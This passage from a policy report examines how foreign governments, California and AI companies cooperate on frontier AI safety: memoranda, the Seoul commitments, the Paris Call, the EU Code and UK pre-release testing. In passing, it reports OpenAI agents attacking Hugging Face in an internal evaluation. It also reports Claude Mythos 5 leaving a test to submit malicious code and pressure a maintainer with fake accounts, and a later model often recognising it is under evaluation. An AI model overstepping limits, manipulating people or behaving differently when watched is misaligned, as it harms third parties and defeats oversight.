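The tax dispute may be the better guide to how the president would react to an agreement on AI, because a memorandum about wind farms costs American technology companies nothing. If Britain and California agreed on something that put new burdens on OpenAI or Google, he might treat it more like the tax, and Britain has far more trade to lose than California could replace. An agreement on training and shared methods would carry less of this risk than one on stricter rules.

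### The EU's office in San Francisco

The European Union has instead talked to California's legislators while they are writing their laws. It opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 and sent an envoy, Gerard de Graaf, to run it. The office promotes EU technology policy and answers to the EU's delegation in Washington. In the spring of 2024, de Graaf met Scott Wiener, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and two other state legislators who were working on AI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, this was at least the sixth trip to Sacramento by EU officials in two months.

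Much of the discussion was about how the law should define AI. De Graaf's office worked on this with Bauer-Kahan and Tom Umberg, who chaired the state Senate's judiciary committee. De Graaf argued that if two governments begin with very different definitions, their rules can hardly converge. Umberg said the committee's lawyers had met EU officials many times. The EU was one influence on the committee's definition, along with the work of federal agencies and the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development.

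De Graaf estimated that three of the bills then before the legislature would together cover 70–80% of the EU's AI Act. This proved too optimistic, as Newsom vetoed one of them, Wiener's SB 1047, a few months later. The office could explain European law to the people drafting Californian bills, but it had no say in what the governor would sign.

The contacts continued after SB 53. *Brussels to the Bay*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes a public discussion that the EU's San Francisco office organised with Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani and a technology specialist from the European Commission's AI Office. The panel explained the EU's Code of Practice and touched on Newsom's signing of SB 53. Events like this help the two sides understand each other's rules, and the EU can hold them without a signed agreement. But the EU broadcast this discussion online, so it was not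 a suitable place to share information that developers had given regulators in confidence.

The office has the most influence before a law passes. If the EU wants California to share incident reports, its officials would do better to ask legislators to amend SB 53 than to ask the governor for another memorandum.

### California in a World Health Organization network

The federal government completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026 (HHS, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). The next day, Newsom announced that California had become the first US state to join the WHO-coordinated Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom meets with World Health Organization Director-General*, 2026).

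GOARN's members hold a weekly call about health emergencies around the world, get regular updates on outbreaks, and can use a WHO platform that scans public sources for early signs of disease. California's public health director, Erica Pan, said this helps the state anticipate threats earlier (WRVO's *As the U.S. bids adieu to the World Health Organization* (2026)).

Illinois, New York State and New York City announced in February that they were also joining the network, as Cullinan reported in *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* (2026). The network accepted Colorado's health department in March. Washington State announced its entry on 1 April, according to WSNA's *Washington joins World Health Organization's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*. A week later, the Hawaiʻi Department of Health's *DOH Joins Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (2026)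 reported that Hawaii had joined.

None of these states joined the WHO itself, as Lattof notes in *Colorado's Involvement in National and Global Public Health Networks* (2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature. Only national governments can be members, and many WHO meetings remain closed to states. The states also differ in what they can contribute. Colorado can share information and perhaps technical advice, but its health department cannot send people to outbreaks abroad.

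The US Department of Health and Human Services responded that "States do not set U.S. foreign policy." The federal government prefers to exchange health aid for outbreak information in deals with individual countries, and Cullinan reported that it had signed 16 such memoranda by February, all with African countries. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, thought the federal government should keep using the WHO's scanning platform because it would be very hard to replicate. He was less sure about California's decision, which he said might be a publicity stunt, and he noted that the WHO had not clarified the state's status. Two weeks later a senior WHO official welcomed the states and invited others to apply, which settles most of the doubt about their status.

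California had therefore joined a technical body that the federal government was leaving, and other states did the same despite the federal objection. The states could move quickly because the network had existed since 2000 and already admitted universities, laboratories and charities. Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health at Duke University, praised the move but feared that health officials in states outside the network would have worse information than those inside it.

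States currently have no comparable opening in AI. The closest equivalent is the international network of AI testing bodies, which the United States has not left. If it did leave, the remaining members would have to decide whether to admit a state at all, and they might ask what it could contribute. When New York joined the health network, Governor Hochul could offer the state's laboratories and skilled staff, but New York's AI office has barely begun to hire.

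The health network is also backed by a treaty, the International Health Regulations, which sets out what WHO members must do about health risks that could cross borders. An AI network would depend much more on what governments and companies chose to disclose.

Privacy regulation is another precedent. California's privacy agency belongs to the Global Privacy Assembly, which had about 140 data protection authorities as members in 2024. California's was then the only one from a US state. The agency can audit and fine businesses, and under its founding law it must align its approach with those of other jurisdictions where possible. No California agency has a similar role for frontier AI. If the state created one, foreign regulators would have an obvious counterpart, and an international network would have a better reason to admit California.

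### The argument against relying on states

In *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025) warn that states may be less able than the federal government to resist pressure from the AI industry, and use California as their example. They also expect states to struggle with a patchwork of rules. Their third objection, the most relevant to foreign governments, is that putting states first "undermines US AI leadership abroad, and degrades American AI security and diplomacy".

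The California and New York bills were weakened before they became law, which supports the first warning. But Congress has yet to pass any frontier AI law. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes states as "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress has been slow to act. For now, a foreign government that rejects California's rules as too weak has no stronger American rules to turn to.

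The patchwork is a smaller problem for frontier safety, where the state laws are so alike.

The diplomatic objection is harder to answer. If Britain can get what it wants from California, it has less reason to make concessions to the federal government. American negotiators may also find it harder to promise anything on behalf of the whole country if a large state is making its own arrangements. During a serious incident, a foreign government could receive different accounts from state and federal officials.

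Tech Policy Press' *Do We Need a NIST for the States* accepts that states lack the staff and institutions to conduct foreign policy on technology, but argues that this "isn't an insurmountable problem". States increasingly refer to international standards in their laws, and Americans could benefit from this where other regions are ahead, as the EU is on AI auditing. This argument works well for technical rules. California can adopt an international method for testing models without diplomats, and a company that follows the method satisfies people in several countries at once. But shared standards don't help in an emergency, when someone has to decide within hours what to tell another government.

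Kennedy and colleagues also assume that Washington wants to lead. Their article appeared in February 2025, and the administration has opposed global AI rules since then. California can hardly undermine negotiations that the federal government will not enter. It could do more damage where the federal government is negotiating, above all with China. California already has climate memoranda with China's national planning commission and several Chinese provinces and cities. Kennedy and colleagues would have a strong case if California began separate talks with these bodies about AI incidents while Washington was still setting up its own channel with Beijing, but their case against a Danish visit to Cal OES is much weaker.

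### After Newsom

When Newsom signed the Danish memorandum, he called California "a stable, reliable partner". By then his administration had partnerships in 27 countries, according to the California Governor's Office's *California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts* (2025). In Munich the following February, he said that California's commitment, unlike Trump's administration, was not temporary. Newsom cannot serve a third term, however, and his successor, elected in November 2026, takes office in January 2027, two years before Trump is due to leave.

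The memoranda remain in effect after Governor Newsom leaves office, Denmark's until August 2030 and the United Kingdom's until February 2031, unless someone ends them early. A new governor who had no interest in them could abandon them without giving formal notice. California could send less senior officials to the annual meetings and then stop holding them, and neither foreign government would have any legal remedy.

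The governor also decides which AI bills become law, unless two-thirds of each house votes to override a veto. New York and Illinois have passed AI laws too, so R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* exaggerates when it complains that the pace of American AI innovation depends on the "whim" of whoever holds that office. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 within about a year, and a governor with different views might have done the opposite. His successor cannot repeal SB 53 without the legislature, but could veto an amendment that let Cal OES share reports abroad, and could withdraw Newsom's September 2026 executive order on audits and incident reporting.

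California's climate record gives foreign governments some reason for confidence. Chris Field of Stanford University told KQED that the state's climate partnerships with other countries go back at least to George W. Bush's presidency. Governors of both parties have led California since then. But an established regulator supported those partnerships, and its staff kept working on the same problems whoever was governor. Foreign officials who want AI cooperation to last should get to know the staff of Cal OES and the legislature's committees as well as the new governor.

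The British side of the agreement could change too. Reform UK, a right-wing party, was leading the national polls when Miliband signed it. The party's deputy leader, Richard Tice, has said he would scrap the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which is California's official point of contact in London.

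## Declarations that companies signed for foreign governments

California's memoranda commit state officials to meetings, but companies own the models, and foreign governments have also asked them directly for promises. Companies made one set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and another in Paris in November 2026. Both sets are voluntary. Signing the European Union's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a company that declines must still obey the AI Act.

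### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and four more joined later. The 20 signatories included three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as companies from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The Biden administration was taking part in these summits, so the companies' commitments added to federal cooperation, but in 2025 they became closer to a substitute for it.

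The central promise was to set risk thresholds. Each company would decide in advance how much severe risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and describe what it would do if a model exceeded it. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below that level, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks setting this out before the next summit, in February 2025.

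Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate a model that gives an untrained person real help with a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model does. The company can add filters and test again, but it has promised to withhold the model if the filters fail. On paper, this promise is stronger than California's SB 53, which requires a company to withhold a model only if the company's own framework does. But each company chooses its own threshold and can choose one it never expects to reach.

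Another clause limits what foreign governments can learn. Companies may keep information from the public if releasing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets, but they should still share it with trusted parties, including their home governments. For OpenAI, that means the US government, and South Korea gained no claim to the company's confidential test results by hosting the summit.

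### How well they kept the Seoul commitments

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would still have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would accept, and most did not specify the capabilities at which it would pause development.

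The scoring criteria are stricter than the commitments, so a score of 8% does not mean that a company broke 92% of its promises. A high score also doesn't prove that a company follows its framework. But the companies had promised to say when they would not go ahead, so frameworks without stopping points fail a standard the companies themselves accepted.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The scores could reflect only what companies had disclosed, so some of the companies that scored zero may have had security measures they didn't disclose. Foreign officials who try to check a promise from published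 documents will have the same problem.

### The Paris Call and its signatories

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft took part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together.

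US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Bessent was promoting a direct line to Beijing for AI incidents that same week, so the administration evidently saw some use in sharing warnings. Its absence from the list fits its preference for arrangements it controls.

Early reports counted six governments and ten companies. That matches the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The latest official list, dated 10 November, is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It has nine governments and nine companies. The added governments are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the nine companies are Anthropic, Black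 Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Canadian list includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company, but the Dutch list omits it without explanation. Sakana may have withdrawn, or someone may have made a mistake. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, so the list may well change again.

Britain is the most important addition. Like the United States, it had refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, and it has one of the strongest government testing bodies in the world.

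The text differs slightly between the governments' versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both call for urgent results on "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version omits "verification". The omission matters less because no version creates a body to verify that the signatories keep their promises.

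### The three commitments

#### Common methods for testing

Under the first commitment, governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish their test results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

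If they did all this, a Norwegian official could compare an OpenAI model with one from Mistral on the same test. Today, companies often use different tests, or run the same test under different conditions, so their results are hard to compare.

The signatories promise to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, however, and nobody has said who decides which findings are sensitive. The repository "could" include test methods and risk assessments but does not have to. It has no deadline, and no organisation is responsible for building it. The most likely candidate is the international network of public testing bodies, whose possible role the Call mentions. The United States still belongs to that network, so American government experts might help write the methods for a declaration their government did not sign.

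#### Responsibility and outside evaluation

The second commitment contains the strongest sentence in the Call. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. But the standards must be "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The US government has set no binding safety standards for frontier models, and California is not a national authority, so, read narrowly, the commitment does not hold OpenAI and Anthropic to any American standards.

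A French official could argue for a broader reading, because the Call does not limit a company to the authorities of its home country. A standard recognised in France or the UK might then count wherever the company has its headquarters. An American company's lawyers would surely dispute this reading, since it would be a remarkable commitment for the company to have made. The signatory governments could test it by jointly recognising a standard and asking the companies to confirm that they will follow it.

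The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies can therefore continue as before, even if they admit hardly any outside testers. The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such qualification, though companies still choose how much detail to give.

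Developers also commit to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This is one of the more useful promises, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so it does not help once someone has stolen a model's weights or downloaded them legally. It also does not require companies to shut a model down at any particular level of danger. The Seoul commitments went further by requiring each company to set a threshold.

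For open models, developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration (altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests) but promise nothing specific about it. A firmer promise would have been awkward for signatories such as Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face, which hosts models that others have altered.

The governments are just as careful about their own duties. They "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, but none of the nine has promised to pass one. Australia might have welcomed such a law after the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

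#### Incident reports and early warnings

The third commitment opens with a promise of information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but its details are much more tentative. The signatories recognise the value of improving existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Suppose OpenAI discovers that its agents have entered a Norwegian health database. OpenAI and Norway have both signed the Call, so OpenAI has agreed that sharing timely information about such incidents is valuable. But it has not agreed to notify Norway within 24 hours, or at all. If OpenAI stayed silent, Norway could quote the declaration but could not point to a missed deadline.

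The Call does at least describe incidents broadly, including serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and other important warning signs of serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify, although Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require anyone to report it. If the signatories agree on a reporting system with this scope, it would cover far more near misses than the California law does.

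Governments also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. An engineer in San Francisco could use a French channel, but France has little power to protect her job, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to foreign authorities. The EU has the same problem. Prović (2025) notes in *From Code to Compliance* that the final Code of Practice only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably would not cover employees in the United States.

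### Macron's case and the objections to it

Macron argued that AI was advancing very quickly and already posed "real risks to our collective security". Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that he therefore wanted the people building the technology and the people governing it to act together. He presented the Call as agreement on three priorities: independent public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers.

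These declarations have some value. A declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic sign alongside Britain, France and Japan gives the governments' officials and the companies' engineers a common list of things to work on. Negotiating a treaty would have taken years, and the United States would probably have refused to join it. A weak text that companies accept can also become the first draft of a stronger one.

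Macron still overstated what he had obtained. He wrote that everyone at the meeting had made commitments, but Bessent attended and his government made none. Macron's summary also omitted the text's heavy qualifications on outside testing. Some press coverage overstated the text too. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, described the companies as committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, whereas the Call commits them only to having the means to do so. Scott was more cautious about enforcement, questioning how effective the Call could be without the United States and China.

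CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that helped organise the 2025 appeal for international "red lines" (limits that no developer would be allowed to cross), said that the Call lacks teeth. The criticism is accurate, since the Call contains no shared limits on risk. Whether that is a reason not to sign depends on what else was available. A government loses little by signing if it uses the Call to start work on common tests and reporting, but it will be worse off if it treats the Call as a substitute for legislation.

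### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary document backed by a law. Thirteen scientists led the drafting, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants over eleven months. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

Much of that last chapter resembles the Seoul commitments. A company writes a safety framework, sets risk thresholds in advance and tests its models at fixed stages of development. It then compares the results with the thresholds and decides whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop. Prović describes the Code as a way to "add legal weight" to norms that had already emerged. That may be the best result of the Seoul commitments so far, because companies found it harder to call a practice unworkable after promising it in public.

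Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't have to show this in some other way and may face closer scrutiny. When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, most of the large American developers were on it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

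| American developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 | Paris Call, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Not on the list |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Not on the list |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Not on the list |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Not on the list |

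Google has not explained in the declaration's published record why it signed the EU's Code but not the Paris Call. A plausible reason is that signing the Code makes it easier to comply with the AI Act, which Google must do to sell its models in Europe. The Paris Call offers no comparable benefit.

Meta is the clearest example of what the law adds, because it signed neither the Code nor the Paris Call. Refusing the Code meant giving up a convenient way to prove compliance, but Meta still has the same legal duties. The EU's AI Office can demand information from Meta and interview its staff, and the Commission can fine it or, in an extreme case, order a model off the market. Meta has no such duties under the Paris Call, and governments can only complain that it stayed out.

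The law also has limits. Prović, who works at the AI Office, warned in 2025 that the office would need far more technical staff to use its powers and enough political support to withstand pressure from Washington. Companies had also threatened to delay releasing their models in Europe. And the act may not cover a model that OpenAI uses only for its own research. The Paris Call explicitly includes internal use, so it covers some of the most worrying models, but it relies on promises rather than enforcement powers.

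The nine governments also differ in how easily they could follow the European example. France, Finland and the Netherlands already have the AI Act. By mid-2025 Britain had delayed its planned frontier AI bill, and its AI Security Institute works with companies as a technical partner but cannot give them orders. Sierra Leone and Bahrain have small markets, so a threat to exclude a model would worry its developer much less. A company's signature may matter more to them than to France because they have fewer alternatives.

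### What a government can do with a signature

Once a company signs a declaration, governments and anyone else can use it as a public standard for criticising the company. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without a full safety report and did not publish a detailed one until weeks later. The company replied that it was honouring its commitments. The accusation attracted press attention, but no court or committee was responsible for deciding who was right.

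Such criticism works best when a promise is specific. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025, but a company accused of failing to support outside testing "where appropriate" can always answer that it judged testing inappropriate. The Paris Call is therefore less useful to critics than the Seoul commitments, even though the governments wrote it two years later, after several serious incidents.

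A broken promise can occasionally lead to a legal remedy, though usually not for the government that received it. California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over its safeguards, can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks the framework it published under SB 53. Foreign governments could therefore strengthen the Paris Call indirectly by asking Anthropic and OpenAI to copy their promises on shutdown mechanisms and incident alerts into the frameworks that the state requires. If OpenAI wrote in its framework that it would warn an affected government within three days and then failed to, the attorney general could take it to court.

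Companies might refuse to repeat their promises where someone can enforce them, since their lawyers would see the danger. But if a company refused, the other signatories would learn how much weight to give the promise it signed in Paris.

### When a rival stays out or a company changes its policy

Some promises are useful even if competitors do not sign. If OpenAI warns Norway about an intrusion, Norway benefits whether or not Google would do the same. Published test results are also useful from a single company, although they become more useful as more companies join.

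Promises to hold back are different, because a company that keeps them may lose customers to one that never made them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its promise now depends partly on the behaviour of companies that have promised nothing. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

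In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It reasoned that a pause by one company would do little good if the others continued. The argument is reasonable, and a government might agree with it, but it applies when stopping is expensive and rivals are close behind, which is when the pledge would have mattered.

Neither company needed a foreign government's permission to make these changes. The Seoul commitments let the companies decide what their frameworks contained, and the Paris Call does not require a signatory to tell the others when it weakens its policy. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, so for now a Dutch or Japanese official is more likely to learn of a change through California law than through the declaration their governments signed.

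The EU Code handles this better because the AI Act still applies to a company that withdraws its signature, and to any competitor that sells a similar model in Europe. This removes some of the advantage of staying out. It would not help with a Chinese developer that ignored the European market and released its model's weights publicly. No Chinese company has signed in Paris, although three signed in Seoul.

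The governments behind the Paris Call could partly fix the weakness without a new law by asking each company to give 60 days' notice before it weakens a safety policy and to say which threshold or safeguard it intends to change. The company could still go ahead, but the governments would have time to object, compare its plans with other developers' practices, and decide whether to regulate.

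## Testing agreements between AI companies and foreign institutes

The companies that signed the Paris Call promised very little about outside testing, but several of them already let a foreign government test their models. Britain set up the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading American developers now let it test models before release. The Compact Clause restricts only states, so Anthropic can let Britain test an unreleased model without Congress's consent. It still has to deal with the executive branch, which acted twice in 2026 to keep new American models from foreigners.

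### The British memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The earliest, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), commits the two sides to continue Anthropic and the institute's existing research on AI's capabilities and security risks. OpenAI promised less in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), under which its work with the institute "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

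Google went furthest, agreeing in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum does not define priority access or mention testing before release. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes the agreement as focused on "foundational security and safety research", which is not the same as checking each new model.

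| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Work with the institute | Continued research on capabilities and risks | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" to models, and joint research |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
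| Rules on ending it early | None | None | None |
| Rules on publishing results | None | None | None |

None of the three agreements is legally binding, so either side can stop at any time. California's memorandum with Denmark is also non-binding, but it provides for 60 days' notice.

The working rules are probably in other documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to partnerships they already had with the institute, and all three memoranda allow for binding agreements. Such agreements might well set how long the testers keep a model, what they must keep secret and whether the company sees their findings first. Another government could not copy the British arrangement from the published texts.

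Most of each memorandum is about business. Anthropic is helping to improve online government services, OpenAI may invest in British data centres, and Google will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. The companies therefore have a reason to cooperate with the institute, because the same government is a potential customer, but ministers also have a reason to avoid embarrassing a supplier. Google's memorandum partly addresses this problem by stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it bids for public contracts.

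### What the testers learn

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 show what such access can reveal and what can go wrong.

The testers gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases and deliberately left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026)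 found that this caused no real-world harm but still called it a serious incident.

Foreign officials could not have learned this from a company's safety framework. The institute published an incident report on 4 August, and on 23 October it and Anthropic released separate studies of why the model had behaved that way. Outsiders could therefore compare Anthropic's explanation with that of a government body that had run the tests. The memoranda give the institute no right to publish, but in this case it published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself.

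The incident also supports the argument for restricting access. The institute had connected a model with strong hacking abilities to the internet, a standard practice it has since ended. A newer institute with fewer specialists could make a worse mistake. Before a company hands over a model, an American official can fairly ask how the foreign government will contain it.

The institute later tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model in November. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety.

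Anthropic found a related pattern using a different measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The British figure is higher partly because it counts every case in which the model considered that it might be being tested, whether or not it acted differently. The paper mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The British institute is one of the few outside bodies that could try to measure this.

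The finding gives British ministers a reason to put less trust in good test results, including those that companies publish, but it gave them no power over the release.

### Access for other governments

Britain appears to test American models before release more regularly than any other foreign government. One goal of the memorandum that the Australian Government (2026) published with Anthropic in April is to keep Australians safe. But Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute in May, so it had no established body to test a model if Anthropic had offered one.

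Australia may get more from Britain. The agreement the two countries signed in May covers information on emerging capabilities and risks, as well as the best ways to test AI systems, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June (AISI). These arrangements share British expertise with governments that would take years to build their own. Britain probably does not share everything its institute knows, since a developer that shows it an unreleased model in confidence will expect the details to stay private.

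The institute also publishes some of its testing software, which any government can use to test a model already on sale. By then it is too late to ask the developer to fix a problem before release, but a ministry could still decide not to install the model in its hospitals.

The only well-documented case of a developer withholding a model from a government's testers involved Britain's testers, in September 2026. Developers may have privately refused other governments, and neither side would have much reason to announce it.

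### The export control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump set up his voluntary scheme for federal access to new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

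Anthropic said the US government had given no specific details of its concern, according to Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled Mythos and Fable for everyone.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban extended to people who were using the models to protect computer systems in partner countries. The licence requirement applied regardless of country or purpose, so it covered both a government tester in London and a customer in Beijing. If Anthropic followed it strictly, the British institute lost access too.

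On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now supply American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, Lutnick dropped it for both models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to end the dispute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The federal government therefore ended up with better access than before, while allied governments had learned that they could lose theirs suddenly.

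An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which left the court little to decide.

The administration had already acted against Anthropic in February, when the Defense Department, which it calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger government systems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the designation led some observers to suspect that the June order was aimed at Anthropic in particular. The security concern may still have been genuine, but the government never publicly explained why it had not treated other developers' models the same way.

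### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners. For the first time, it had left the British institute out of its testing before a release. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The government replied that only the previous week the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

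At first this looked like Anthropic's own decision. Ruberry (2026) wrote on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that the company had declined to submit its model. It declined less than a month after the institute's critical incident report, so an outsider could have suspected retaliation.

A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already announced that it was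 working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners.

Britain's test of GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict the official's account, since American testers may have finished testing the model first. The official's reason is also sensible. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government that gets access first can repair its own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. But British hospitals and power stations run much of the same software, and under this policy they have to wait to repair it.

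Politico described a request rather than an order, but Anthropic had little reason to test whether it could refuse so soon after June, when the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market in a day. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

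The restriction lasted about six weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays the Telegraph's 11 October report that the administration had dropped its request. Neither the White House nor the companies confirmed this at the time, but the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before the November release, which suggests the Telegraph was right.

### How Washington could do it again

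#### Export controls

The June order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

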